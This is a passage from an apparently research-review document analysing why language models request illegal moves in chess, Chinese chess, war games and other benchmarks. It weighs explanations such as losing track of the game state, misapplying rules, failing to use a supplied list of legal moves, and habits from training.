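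Meaningful names help models keep track of a game's state. Replacing the names in the rules with random strings lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's five-turn rate from 73.4% to 64.3%, and replacing them with unrelated dictionary words lowered it to 52.3%. With generic labels such as "term1", the loss grew with the length of the sequence, from 8.9 percentage points after one turn to 18.1 after ten. The rules were logically identical in every version, so the model's ability to update a state depends partly on wording.

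Some neural networks can track a chess position exactly. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained small networks on 10 million human games only to do this. Given the moves, a network has to output the full state after each one: the contents of all 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights, en passant squares and the move counters. A state counts as correct only if every entry is right. The largest networks, with about 35 to 43 million parameters, got 99.95–99.99% of states right on new human games.

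The networks were less accurate on games made up of random legal moves. On random games of the same length as the human ones, the largest networks got 96.60–99.03% of states right. On random games of their full, often much greater length, accuracy ranged from 61% to about 80%. The networks had learned to follow the sort of games people play better than they had learned the rules for updating a board. Among the smallest networks, recurrent ones, which carry a running state from one move to the next, clearly outperformed a transformer, which looks back over all the earlier moves.

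These networks were trained directly to report the board, unlike general language models. Their results show that a network can learn to track the board exactly and that its tracking gets worse in less familiar games, but these results are weak evidence of how often a chatbot loses track.

### Applying the rules

A model can have the right position and still get the legal moves wrong. In chess tests by Świechowski and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact position after a known move 85% of the time, but the exact set of legal moves only 15% of the time.

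The 15% figure exaggerates how often the model would request an illegal move. An answer that lists 29 of 30 legal moves counts as wrong, although requesting any of those 29 would be legal. A more forgiving measure divides the number of moves that appear in both the model's answer and the correct set by the number that appear in either one. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.78 on this measure in chess. It usually listed many of the legal moves, even if it left some out or added illegal ones.

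Some of the mistakes came from rules that the models had added themselves. In the game Farmers, the models assumed that buying one commodity replaces another that the player already holds, which common sense would suggest but the written rules don't include. In Battlebrushes, where pieces move only up, down, left or right, models sometimes proposed diagonal moves. The movement rule refers to "adjacent" squares, and a separate rule defines that word, so a model that relies on its everyday meaning will get the legal moves wrong. Across the games, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also less successful when rules depended on longer chains of other rules (its success had a correlation of −0.53 with the length of the longest chain).

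Much of the failure on unfamiliar chess boards involves the rule that a player in check must get out of it. The player to move was in check in 54.0% of the randomly arranged positions but in only 0.4% of the common openings. With moderate reasoning, nearly all of GPT-5's remaining errors on the random boards came from positions involving check, where it made illegal moves 21.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% in the others.

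Simple misreading is an unlikely cause for that model, because the boards without check were just as strange. A player in check has to notice an attack that may come from the far side of the board, then find one of the few moves that answer it. This mostly requires applying a rule, although misreading one square on the line of attack could also lead to an illegal move. The weaker models also had trouble when they were not in check. GPT-4o's illegal rate in those positions rose from 32.7% when the positions came from random play to 51.7% when the pieces were placed at random.

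*LUDOBENCH* separates failures by rule in a simpler game. The prompt gives the positions of all the pieces, the dice roll and the rules, but does not list the legal moves. The model only has to name one of its four pieces. Each type of situation has 40 test positions, so the figures for each type are rough.

Qwen-Plus almost never requested an illegal move except when a piece would overshoot the finish. It had no trouble with captures, safe squares or ordinary moves into the home path, which require reading the same kind of position. This suggests that it could read the board but did not reliably apply the rule that a piece must reach the finish by an exact roll.

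Qwen-2.5-7B was much less selective. It made illegal requests in 50–68% of positions in most categories, but in none in the three categories where the dice showed a six. A six lets a player bring out a new piece as well as move an existing one, which makes far more of the possible answers legal. A model that understood little of the position could therefore look competent in those categories. A low illegal rate is weak evidence of good state tracking unless a random guess would often have been illegal.

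### Hidden information in a war game

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) is the clearest attempt to explain illegal requests in whole games as the result of models losing track of the game. Two models command armies on a 13-by-7 grid, and each tries to destroy the other's base. Fog of war hides everything outside the detection range of a player's own units and buildings. On each turn, a model may order up to three actions, such as moving a tank or building a mine. The engine discards illegal actions and lists the failures in the next turn's prompt.

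Fifteen reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini Pro 3.1, had played 54 matches by June 2026. Of their 5,258 actions, 295 (5.6%) were illegal. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.1% for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 8.6% for Grok 4.3.

The models in these results apparently had to work out for themselves which actions were legal. The system prompt contains the rules and the format for each type of action. It also describes the information that arrives every turn, which includes units, buildings, terrain and a few aids such as the free cells next to the base, but no list of legal actions.

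| Reason for rejection | Illegal actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cell outside the player's field of view | 101 | 34.2% |
| Unit does not exist or belongs to the opponent | 55 | 18.6% |
| Cell already has a building | 35 | 11.9% |
| Destination out of range | 22 | 7.5% |
| No valid enemy target in the cell | 14 | 4.7% |
| Unknown type of action | 14 | 4.7% |
| Ground unit ordered onto a building | 13 | 4.4% |
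| Destination occupied by another unit | 11 | 3.7% |
| All other reasons | 30 | 10.2% |

Ricci attributes three of these groups to fog or outdated information: cells out of view, missing units and missing targets. Together they make up 170 of the 295 illegal actions, or about 58%. Ricci therefore treats the illegal rate mainly as a measure of belief tracking, or how well a model maintains an estimate of a world it can only partly see.

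The counts don't show whether the model has lost track of the game. The largest group of illegal requests breaks a rule that players may build only on cells they can currently see. To follow this rule, the model only has to work out which cells are visible from the positions and detection ranges of its own pieces. It doesn't need any belief about what the fog conceals, so a failure may be an ordinary mistake in applying the rule.

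However, some errors in this group could be real failures to update the model's picture of the game. The engine carries out a player's actions in order, so if a model moves a scout away and then tries to build on a cell that only the scout could see, the build fails. The prompt includes a warning about this case, but the published categories do not show how often it happened.

The models also had little opportunity to act on outdated beliefs about the game, because each turn was a fresh call to the model with the current state, the results of the previous turn and a record of diplomatic messages. What a model had believed ten turns earlier could affect its orders only if a message mentioned it. When a model ordered a unit that did not exist, it had probably misread the current state or invented the name, or it may have confused a unit it had just lost with one it still had.

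On the other hand, Ricci's grouping leaves out attempts to build on a cell that already has a building or to move onto an occupied one, which may well happen because the model is wrong about what is there. Adding those 59 actions raises the share from 58% to 78%. Removing the field-of-view errors from the original grouping instead lowers it to 23%. The 58% figure therefore reflects one reasonable classification among several, and a better estimate would require checking the public replays for what each model knew when it made the request.

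### Finding the board inside small networks

All these tests infer a model's picture of the game from its answers, but with small networks, researchers can also examine the internal activations. Much of this work uses a probe, a simple classifier like the one that Cao and colleagues used to read the board from OthelloGPT's activations. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) recount the early results in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Toshniwal and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in 2022, and Li and colleagues did the same for Othello in 2023. The researchers found information about the board inside the networks, even though the networks had seen only moves. Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, argued that the networks also used this information to choose moves.

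A 2024 analysis of the Othello network soon raised doubts, describing the network's knowledge as a "bag of heuristics", meaning separate shortcuts rather than a single coherent model of the board. Vafa and colleagues argued in the same year that a network can predict moves very well while its internal model of the game is incoherent. The 2026 results of Cao and colleagues are consistent with this view, since their network made illegal moves even though the probe was almost always right.

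Balogh and Jelasity raised further doubts by testing chess networks against an opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves. They trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, using different sets of games and training goals. The networks with the most training data made legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time in ordinary test games.

The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. In its most effective form, it chooses the move after which the network assigns the highest probability to a single illegal reply. Against the networks trained on 10 million random games, this led the network to make an illegal move before the game ended in 97–99% of games.

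Networks trained on 16 million human games looked much less prone to illegal moves. When play began from familiar openings, the opponent drew an illegal move from the standard network in just under 40% of games. When play began after 60 random moves (30 by each player), it did so in 86.4%. Even an opponent that moved at random drew an illegal move in 49.5% of games from those positions, compared with 10.7% from familiar openings. The networks' high rates of legal moves thus depended heavily on the games staying ordinary, much as with the language models of Pleiss and colleagues.

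Balogh and Jelasity also ran something close to a direct test of the view that a model's illegal move is legal on its own board. They used an opponent that chose moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. When the network then made an illegal move, they checked whether that move would have been legal on the board that the probe recovered. For networks trained on the larger sets of 8 to 16 million games, this was true of only 2–19% of the illegal moves. For networks trained on 500,000 games, it was true of 26–58%. (The paper's main text defines this measure the opposite way from the table's caption, but the researchers' conclusion fits only the caption.)

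In the better-trained networks, the board a probe recovered usually ruled out the illegal move. This was true even though the opponent had been trying to corrupt that board, which should have favored the view that the model had lost track of the game. A wrong board was a major cause of illegal moves only in networks trained on little data.

A defender of the view could answer that the network's move might depend on a less accurate representation of the board than the one the probe found. Information can be present in a network without affecting its choice of move. Evidence for this comes from Balogh and Jelasity, who calculated separately how the network's final internal representation would have to change to improve the probe's reading of the board and to improve the predicted move. The two directions of change were almost at right angles, so the two tasks seem to use largely separate information.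 Training a network to output the state of the board while it learned to predict moves also did little to increase the share of its moves that were legal.

If, as this answer implies, the move depends on scattered cues and not on anything resembling a board, it is unclear what it would mean for the network to have a wrong picture. Some of the networks suddenly became unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The number of moves already played should hardly affect a network that works from the current board.

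Large language models differ from these small networks in size and training, and many can reason in text before they answer. The small networks also never receive a list of the legal moves. Their main lesson for larger models is that being able to recover or describe the correct board does not guarantee a legal move.

### When the legal moves are in the prompt

The main objection to this view is that if the prompt contains a correct list of legal moves, a model doesn't need to keep track of the game to choose a legal one. It can copy any entry. Losing track might lead it to copy a bad move, but not an illegal one.

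Good evidence supports the objection. Qwen3-8B rarely found a legal chess move by itself but almost always chose one when given a list of legal moves. In the card game that Ananda Kumar studied, two models played poorly and could not see the order of the deck, but they almost never requested an illegal move. Nearly all the evidence that models lose track of the game comes from prompts that don't list the legal moves, including those in *Age of LLM*, *LUDOBENCH* and the study of unfamiliar chess positions. Pleiss and colleagues themselves suggest adding a version in which models choose from the complete set of legal moves.

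The best reply is that a list in the prompt helps only if the model uses it. A model might settle on a move that seems natural and write it down without checking the list. Its picture of the game would then matter as much as if there were no list. But models clearly do consult the list at least sometimes. In the chess tournament of Liu and colleagues, adding a list prevented most illegal requests and changed which legal moves some models chose.

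A weaker form of this view is that models ignore the list on some turns. To estimate how many, let r₀ be a model's illegal rate without a list and r₁ its illegal rate with one. Suppose the model relies on its own picture of the game for a share q of its requests and copies a move from the list without error for the rest. Then r₁ = q × r₀, so q = r₁ / r₀. For GPT-4.1 in Blitz chess, q is 1.6 / 18.4, or about 9%. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 0.5 / 40.8, or about 1%.

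Occasionally skipping the list would therefore be enough to produce all of a model's remaining illegal requests. The estimate assumes that skipping does not depend on how difficult the position is. If a model skips the list mainly when a move looks obvious, its own picture of the game is probably more accurate than usual on those turns, and q would have to be higher. The calculation does not show that skipping is the cause, because occasional copying errors could produce the same rates.

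Removing the board is a partial test, because a model that relies on its own picture of the position should then request more illegal moves, while one that copies from the list should not. In the Blindfold games with a list of legal moves, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 did request illegal moves more often, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet requested them slightly less often. The two increases are only suggestive, because the long conversation could have caused them instead.

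The illegal requests are better evidence. If a model lost track of the game, its request should often be legal in a closely related position, such as the one before the last move, or the current one with the other side to move or without the check. If it made a copying error, its request should instead resemble an entry on the list, perhaps with one character changed. Because chess moves in UCI notation are so short, some requests would fit either description by chance, and a researcher would need to compare the results with those for randomly chosen illegal moves.

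An experiment could separate the two causes more cleanly by making the board and the list conflict. The prompt would keep the correct list but show a board with one piece altered, so that an attractive move looked possible on the board but was not on the list. A model that chose from its own picture of the board would often request that move, while one that copied from the list never would. The difference between how often a model requested the move with the altered board and with the unaltered one would measure how often it followed the board instead of the list.

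## The view that the model fails to follow the instruction to use the list

Another explanation for illegal requests is that the model fails to follow a simple instruction. The prompt tells it to choose a move from a list, and the model requests one that isn't on it.

The best argument for this view is that using a list and playing a game are separate abilities. In chess tests by Liu and colleagues, a small Qwen model that rarely found a legal move by itself chose from a list more reliably than a much larger model. In *LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo won none of its 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, but it never forfeited a game through invalid replies. DeepSeek-R1 won 7 of its 30 games but forfeited 18 through invalid replies.

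Some researchers build this view into their definitions. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition in which language models play social and strategic games, defines invalid actions as replies that fail to comply with the game's instructions, which includes missing actions and wrong formats as well as broken rules. This definition is convenient for scoring, but it doesn't identify the cause of an illegal request. It counts every illegal request as a failure to follow instructions, even if the model had no list and couldn't work out what the rules allowed.

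### From the list to a legal request

Choosing from a list involves several steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | How it can fail | Likely illegal request |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the list | The model answers from the board or the earlier moves alone | A natural-looking move that is not on the list |
| Keep the list in mind while reasoning | After a long analysis, the model no longer uses the list, or it uses an older one | A move that was legal earlier in the game |
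| Pick an entry | The model settles on a move without checking that it is listed | The move that its reasoning recommends |
| Reproduce the entry exactly | The model changes part of the entry as it writes it down | A move one character away from a legal one |

The harness affects how hard these steps are. In the default version of *LLM CHESS*, the model sees the list only after asking for it. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, tested agents on household and science tasks. Their harness sent a new list only when the available actions had changed, so the current list could be several messages back in the conversation.

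A model can be very reliable at each step and still make illegal requests fairly often. If each of the four steps succeeds independently 99.6% of the time, and every slip leads to an illegal request, the illegal rate is 1 − 0.996⁴ ≈ 1.6%, which is GPT-4.1's rate per request in Blitz chess when the legal moves are listed.

A model that overlooks the list may still produce a legal move. How often it does so depends on its own representation of the game, so only an error in copying a move from the list is purely a failure to follow the instruction.

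### Forfeits in LLM CHESS

Kolasani and colleagues designed their benchmark to test instruction following as well as reasoning. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked moves at random. For every move, the harness began a new conversation without the game's history. The model had ten conversation turns to complete its move and three attempts at each turn to give a valid reply. If it ran out of either, it lost the game, and the researchers counted the loss as an instruction-following error.

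The table shows how the games ended. The averages cover 15 reasoning models and 29 other models.

| Model | Instruction error | Draw | Lost by checkmate | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, reasoning models | 24.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Average, other models | 71.9% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| o3 (medium reasoning) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
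| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.0% | 90.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

These averages leave out 35 models that scored zero because they lost every game through instruction errors. With them included, the average across all 79 models is about 75%.

A figure such as 71.9% is a share of games, not a rate of illegal requests, and it combines several kinds of failure. Some models lost by repeatedly requesting illegal moves, others because the harness could not parse their replies, and others because they never got as far as making a move. Claude 3 Haiku lost 90% of its games by using up the ten turns. The researchers report that such losses typically came from repeatedly alternating between asking for the board and asking for the legal moves.

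Still, the researchers found that some models asked for the legal moves, received them, and then requested a move not among them, which is the error this view is meant to explain.

More reasoning often helped. With its low reasoning setting, o3-mini lost about 29% of 56 games to instruction errors, and with medium it lost 2% of 44 games that way. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 4,500 tokens per move, about twice as many as o3-mini on medium, and forfeited most of its games, so the amount of reasoning alone doesn't determine whether a model ends with a valid command.

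The strongest evidence for the instruction-following view comes from an experiment that combined models. Kolasani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini each propose a reply, and a GPT-4.1 model merged the proposals into one. The combined system scored 62.9, compared with 32.3 for DeepSeek-R1 alone, and none of its games ended in an instruction error. A similar system built around Gemini 2.5 Pro also completed every game. DeepSeek-R1's knowledge of chess had not changed, so many of its losses must have come from the way it turned its chosen move into a command. However, it is unclear how many of the prevented errors were illegal moves, because the merging model also fixed replies that the harness would have failed to parse.

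These results mostly cover models from 2023 to 2025. Kolasani and colleagues say on the project's public leaderboard that the more capable reasoning models of 2025 mastered both the instructions and the chess.

### Simpler prompts and missing lists

If models struggle with instructions, a simpler task should help them. Kolasani and colleagues tested this with o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both set to low reasoning, by moving information from the commands into the prompt. Each figure in the table is a score from 30 games, with a draw counted as half a win.

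| Setup | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default: board and list on request | 73.3 | 61.7 |
| Board in the prompt, list on request | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| List in the prompt, board on request | 93.3 | 68.3 |
| Board and list in the prompt, only the move command left | 96.7 | 71.7 |
| FEN board on request, list on request | 95.0 | 63.3 |
| FEN board on request, no list | 86.7 | 36.7 |

Putting both the board and the list in the prompt raised o4-mini's score from 73.3 to 96.7. This isn't strong support for the view, because the gain could not have come from avoiding forfeits. In the full set of default games, 74 for o4-mini and 52 for Grok 3 Mini, neither model lost a game to an instruction error. About half of o4-mini's default games were draws, and the simpler setup turned most of those draws into wins. The model played better chess when it had fewer commands to manage. It may also have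 made fewer illegal requests, but this can't be determined from the scores, since the harness allows two failed attempts in a row without penalty.

Removing the list from the setup with a FEN board lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0 to 86.7 and Grok 3 Mini's from 63.3 to 36.7. The paper's appendix names this FEN setup as the baseline. In the main text, however, Kolasani and colleagues compare the results without a list with the default setup, where o4-mini scored 73.3, and suggest that some models may be better off without the list. That comparison also includes the effect of switching to a FEN board, which by itself raised o4-mini's score from 73.3 to 95.0.

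The drop for o4-mini is two and a half points over 30 games, which could be chance. Grok 3 Mini's drop is harder to attribute to chance. Its score of 36.7 means it lost at least eight more games than it won. The random opponent almost never checkmated a reasoning model, so invalid replies probably caused nearly all of those losses. Grok 3 Mini received the same kind of instructions in both setups and followed them well enough when it could ask for the list. Without the list, it most likely had trouble finding legal moves, which is a matter of understanding the game.

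### A short menu that never changes

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses invalid actions as a measure of instruction following. Models play 34 browser games from screenshots, some using the keyboard and mouse and others choosing from named actions such as "move left". The prompt states which controls the game allows. The invalid action rate is the share of proposed actions that the harness can't parse or that fall outside those controls.

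The rate of invalid requests was below 0.1% for 15 of the 18 combinations of model and control method. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no invalid requests. The highest rates were 8.3% for GLM-4.6V and 2.7% for Qwen3-VL-30B, both when using named actions.

Even most of these errors were parsing errors in the sense used here. GLM-4.6V gave no usable command in 7.6% of its actions and requested something outside the allowed controls in only 0.7%. Nearly all of Qwen3-VL-30B's errors were missing or broken commands, and its error rate fell below 0.1% when it used the keyboard and mouse instead. A general tendency to disregard instructions should have appeared with both control methods.

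Ouyang and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more likely to forget the available actions in long contexts. The differences between models fit the claim about weaker models. Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but their experiment did not test it. The researchers do not report how the invalid action rate changes with context length. They did vary how much history one model received, which raised its average input from about 1,300 to 3,100 tokens with named actions, but they measured only its progress in the games.

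*GameWorld* also sets an easier task than choosing from a list of legal chess moves. Its controls stay the same for a whole game, so "jump" is a valid action even when it would achieve nothing. In chess, the legal moves change every turn, so a model that relies on a perfect memory of the previous list will sometimes request an illegal move. The low rates show that current models can keep to a short, fixed list, but not that they can always keep to a long one that changes.

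Other researchers interpret similar counts differently. Ricci treats the illegal rate in *Age of LLM* mainly as a measure of how well a model tracks a partly hidden game. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026) also uses the term "invalid action rate", but to describe whether the environment can carry out an action in its current state. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) takes invalid actions as a sign that an agent has misperceived a web page. It is impossible to tell from the rate alone which interpretation is right, because all of these failures raise it.

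### Long lists and false entries

The main objection to the instruction-following view is that it predicts too many errors. If models are bad at copying from lists, they should make illegal requests in any task with a list, and more often when the list is longer. The error rate also shouldn't depend much on the game. Two models made almost no illegal requests in the card game Exploding Kittens, which counts against the simplest version of the view.

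Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on long lists. They compared two ways of telling a model what it can do. One is a full list of executable actions, such as "move apple to desk". The other is a short set of templates, such as "move [OBJ] to [OBJ]", which the model has to fill in. They tested 16 models on 100 tasks in each environment:

- **ALFWorld**, a simulated household, has about 35 available actions at a time, or 11 templates. The full list worked better for every model, by an average of 33.4 points.
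- **SciWorld**, a simulated science laboratory, has about 500 available actions, or 26 templates. The templates worked better for 13 of the 16 models, by an average of 8.1 points.

Xu and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that a model has a fixed "cognitive bandwidth". In their account, reading a long list uses capacity that the model needs for planning, while filling in templates takes a different kind of effort. They offer this as a way to think about the results and do not measure the bandwidth.

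The reversal suggests that very long lists are hard to use, but the two environments also differ in their tasks and scoring. In SciWorld, the list and the history together can exceed the amount of text a model can take in. The published scores measure success at tasks, so a model could lose points by choosing legal but useless actions. But the researchers report that invalid actions followed the same pattern, and were less common with lists in ALFWorld and, for most models, with templates in SciWorld. The researchers describe these actions as malformed commands, but their filter counted any action the environment refused, which would include illegal requests.

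In their second experiment, they kept the ALFWorld tasks the same but expanded the list from about 32 valid actions to 1,024 entries by adding plausible but useless ones. Success rates fell as the list grew, by 10 to 29 percentage points for several of the models.

This controls for the task much better, but the added entries included actions that the environment would refuse. If it refused all of them, a model that picked an entry at random and copied it perfectly would make an illegal request 97% of the time. To avoid the false entries, a model has to know which actions are possible in the household, which a correct list would make unnecessary. We therefore can't attribute the drop to poor copying alone. A better test would add only legal actions that don't help with the task, so that a model could copy any entry without making an illegal request.

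The results may also be out of date. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 87% of the ALFWorld tasks with the ordinary list. *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol completed 94–96%, although its harness also supplied memory and advice. A model that good may also cope much better with a padded list.

### Familiar and unfamiliar games

If copying were the only difficulty, a model should use a list equally well in a game it knows and in one it doesn't. Chinese chess is a useful comparison because it is probably much rarer than chess in most models' training text. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) tested 12 models from 2025 and 2026 on 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model's side could force checkmate. Each model tried every endgame three times. In the main condition, the harness sent an updated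 board and a list of the legal moves after every step. A model lost if it made more than three illegal moves in a row.

With this help, the models lost an average of only 2.7% of attempts through invalid or missing commands. Most of these losses came from Qwen 3.7 Max, which lost 25.5% of its attempts this way. The other 11 models averaged about 0.6%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost none. Most current models thus had little trouble with an unfamiliar game when they were given a list, and Qwen 3.7 Max's problem was not one that language models share. The figures don't rule out occasional illegal requests, since a model could make up to three in a row and still continue.

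In the same experiment, a separate command let the models test a line of up to eight moves on a copy of the board, including the replies they expected from the opponent. The list covered only the current position, not later ones in the line. Of the lines that the harness accepted for testing, 32.3% stopped at an illegal move. This rate is per line, so it can't be compared directly with the share of lost attempts, and models may take less care when errors carry no penalty. Even so, models that almost never lost through invalid commands often tried illegal moves when they had to work out the legal ones themselves.

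In another condition, the models saw the board only at the start and received no lists. Losses through invalid or missing commands rose to 27.6%. This condition also used a different prompt, so the missing list was not the only change. Chai and colleagues checked the prompt's effect with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on endgames that each model had already won.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, attempts won | Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempts won |
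|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with updates and extra commands | 39.7% | 48.3% |
| Original prompt, without either | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Full restricted condition, with its own prompt | 9.5% | 20.0% |

For these two models, most of the decline came from the restricted condition's prompt and feedback, and little from the lack of updates. This gives the instruction-following view some support, because it suggests that how a prompt presents a task can matter more than the information it contains. But the decline is in the winning rates of the two strongest models, and weaker models may well depend more on the list.

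How often models make legal moves depends much more on the game when they have to work out the legal moves themselves. Lou and colleagues, who removed the hints about available moves from some of their games, tested GPT-5.2 on 16 single-player games. It made only legal moves in eight of them, but in Peg Jump, a puzzle in which pegs jump over one another, only 60% of its moves were legal. With high reasoning, it made only legal moves in 14 of the games, but its share of legal moves in Peg Jump rose only to 78%. If the model were simply careless with instructions, its results would not vary this much between games.

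By late 2026, the best models hardly needed a list to make legal moves in ordinary chess. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, gives Gemini 4 Carbon a legal rate of 99.7% on its low setting and 99.8% on medium, over 10 and 13 games. Its prompts describe the position and the earlier moves but don't list the legal ones. In 2025, GPT-4.1 made illegal requests several times as often, even when it was given a list.

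### Numbered options

A harness can also number the options and ask for a number. This makes the last step much easier, because the model only has to write "17" instead of reproducing a whole move. The clearest evidence comes from web browsing. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* reports that invalid actions were common when the agent had to write out both the action and its target, and much less common when it selected an action by its identifier. That setup also expanded the set of actions, so the identifiers may not explain the whole difference.

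Fewer invalid actions don't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because numbering the legal moves also hides many mistakes. In chess, there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to name a start square and a different end square. If 37 moves are legal, they make up less than 1% of these combinations, so a slip in writing out a move will usually produce an illegal request. If the harness instead numbers the moves from 1 to 37, a model that selects move 17 but writes 18 still makes a legal move.

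This works only if the numbers refer to entries on the list. In the tic-tac-toe prompt described at the beginning, the numbers refer to squares, so an answer of 5 is illegal because that square is taken. If the prompt instead numbered the five free squares from 1 to 5, the same answer would be legal.

An experiment on numbering would therefore need to record more than the rate of illegal requests. It could ask the model to name its move in words before giving the number, then check whether the two agree. If numbering helped models use the list, the name and the number would nearly always match. If it only hid the errors, mismatches would replace the illegal requests.

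## The view that habits from training outweigh the stated options

A model may have learned the rule and been given the legal moves, yet still request an illegal one because that move is common in similar text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes part of this pattern, in which models mix up game states and give plausible answers that may be right for games in their training text but are wrong for the current board.

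Habits from training could lead a model to request an illegal castling move. White often castles early by moving the king from e1 to g1, written `e1g1` in UCI notation. White loses the right to castle once the king has moved, even if it later returns to e1. After the king returns, the board can look just as it does in many games where White castled next, but the list of legal moves no longer contains `e1g1`.

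Language models first learn to predict text, and in game records this means predicting the moves people usually play. Later training teaches models to follow instructions, but it adjusts these habits without removing them. The habits can still influence which move a model requests, even when a rule or list in the prompt excludes that move.

This would explain why two models almost always chose from the list in Exploding Kittens, while models in the chess tournament of Liu and colleagues did not. Chess games are probably far more common in training text than records of that card game. It would also explain why Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had learned much more chess than Qwen3-8B, was worse at choosing from a list. A model that has learned more chess may have stronger habits for the list to override. But the same tournament provides a clear counterexample, because extra chess training took the small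 coding model Seed-Coder from the highest rate of illegal moves when given a list to the lowest.

### Why a list leaves illegal moves possible

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. A token's probability never reaches zero, however low its score is.

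In an invented example where each move is a single token, one habitual illegal move scores 4 and each of 20 legal moves scores 1. Since e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and 20 × e¹ ≈ 54.4, the illegal move has a probability of 54.6 / (54.6 + 54.4), or about 50%. Suppose that being on the list adds 3 to a move's score. All 21 moves then score 4, and the illegal move has a probability of 1/21, or about 5%.

If each listed move gets a bonus of b, the probability of the illegal move is 1 / (1 + 20 × e^(b − 3)).

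| Bonus for being on the list | Probability of the illegal move | Most likely single move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | The illegal move |
| 2 | 12% | The illegal move |
| 3 | 4.8% | All equally likely |
| 4 | 1.8% | Any legal move |
| 6 | 0.25% | Any legal move |

The last column matters when the model always outputs its most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. With a bonus of 2, the legal moves have a combined probability of 88%, but each has only 4.4%, which is less than the illegal move's 12%. The model would therefore request the illegal move every time. With a bonus of 4, it would always request a legal move.

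Most moves take several tokens to write, so a habit from training can also affect a move after the model has started writing it. A model might begin a legal king move with `e1` but finish it with `g1`, making it illegal, because `g1` usually comes next in the text it was trained on. Only action masking, which removes illegal options before the model chooses, reduces their probability to zero.

In this simple picture, a bonus of b divides the odds of an illegal request by e^b. When Blitz chess prompts list the legal moves, illegal requests drop by an amount that corresponds to a bonus of about 2.6 for GPT-4.1 and about 4.9 for DeepSeek-V3. The picture can fit the published rates, but it may still be wrong. The rates combine easy and hard positions, and a model that occasionally skipped the list could produce the same rates.

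### A changed rule in atomic chess

Atomic chess tests what happens when a stated rule conflicts with a familiar way of playing. It uses the ordinary board, pieces and notation, but a capture causes an explosion that also destroys nearby pieces. Capturing a rook, which would be a gain in ordinary chess, might therefore destroy the player's own queen if it is next to that rook.

*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. Half of the positions came from ordinary games and half from atomic games. On average, each model's moves reduced its estimated chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times more under atomic rules than under ordinary rules, even when the system prompt gave the changed rule word for word.

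The models may simply be worse at atomic chess, which they have probably seen much less often. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* also reports that performance collapsed when the prompt left out the rule, so the models did use it. The effect was hidden when the researchers did not select for positions where the two sets of rules conflict, but a model that was generally weak at atomic chess should have done worse in unselected positions too.

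However, the selection also picks out positions where one wrong move is very damaging. A fairer comparison would add positions with equally damaging blunders in atomic chess that no player of ordinary chess would consider. If the models avoided those blunders more often, habit would be the better explanation.

The researchers also found a pattern they call unpropagated refutation, in which a model works out that a candidate move violates the stated rule and then submits it anyway. *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* describes the pattern more mildly, as recognizing that a move is bad under atomic rules and still choosing it. The milder description fits the test better because most of the measured errors are blunders, which are bad but legal moves.

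The results still show that a model can fail to follow a stated rule when choosing a move, even after applying the rule correctly to a particular move. The same could happen with a list of legal moves. But a list is much easier to use than the explosion rule, because the model only has to check whether a move is on it, not work out the move's consequences. The size of the atomic chess effect is therefore a poor guide to how often a model follows habit instead of a list.

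### What more reasoning changes

In atomic chess, Co and Konuganti found that more reasoning reduced the mean loss but did not remove the gap between the two sets of rules. Reasoning helped more in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which tested whether models recognized that they needed an external tool and whether they called it. Every task required one. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B recognized the need without calling the tool more often than the reverse, by 42.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the version that reasons at length.

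Reasoning can also lead a model back to the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents well-known math problems and puzzles, altered so that the usual solution no longer applies. One is based on the rabbit puzzle that produces the Fibonacci numbers, but it states that the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A reasoning model noticed this condition, decided that the infertility must be temporary and gave the usual Fibonacci answer.

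The researchers used another language model to judge whether each answer's reasoning reflected the altered conditions. They then calculated how often the answers that did so were correct. The table gives the results for the puzzles, without and with extended reasoning.

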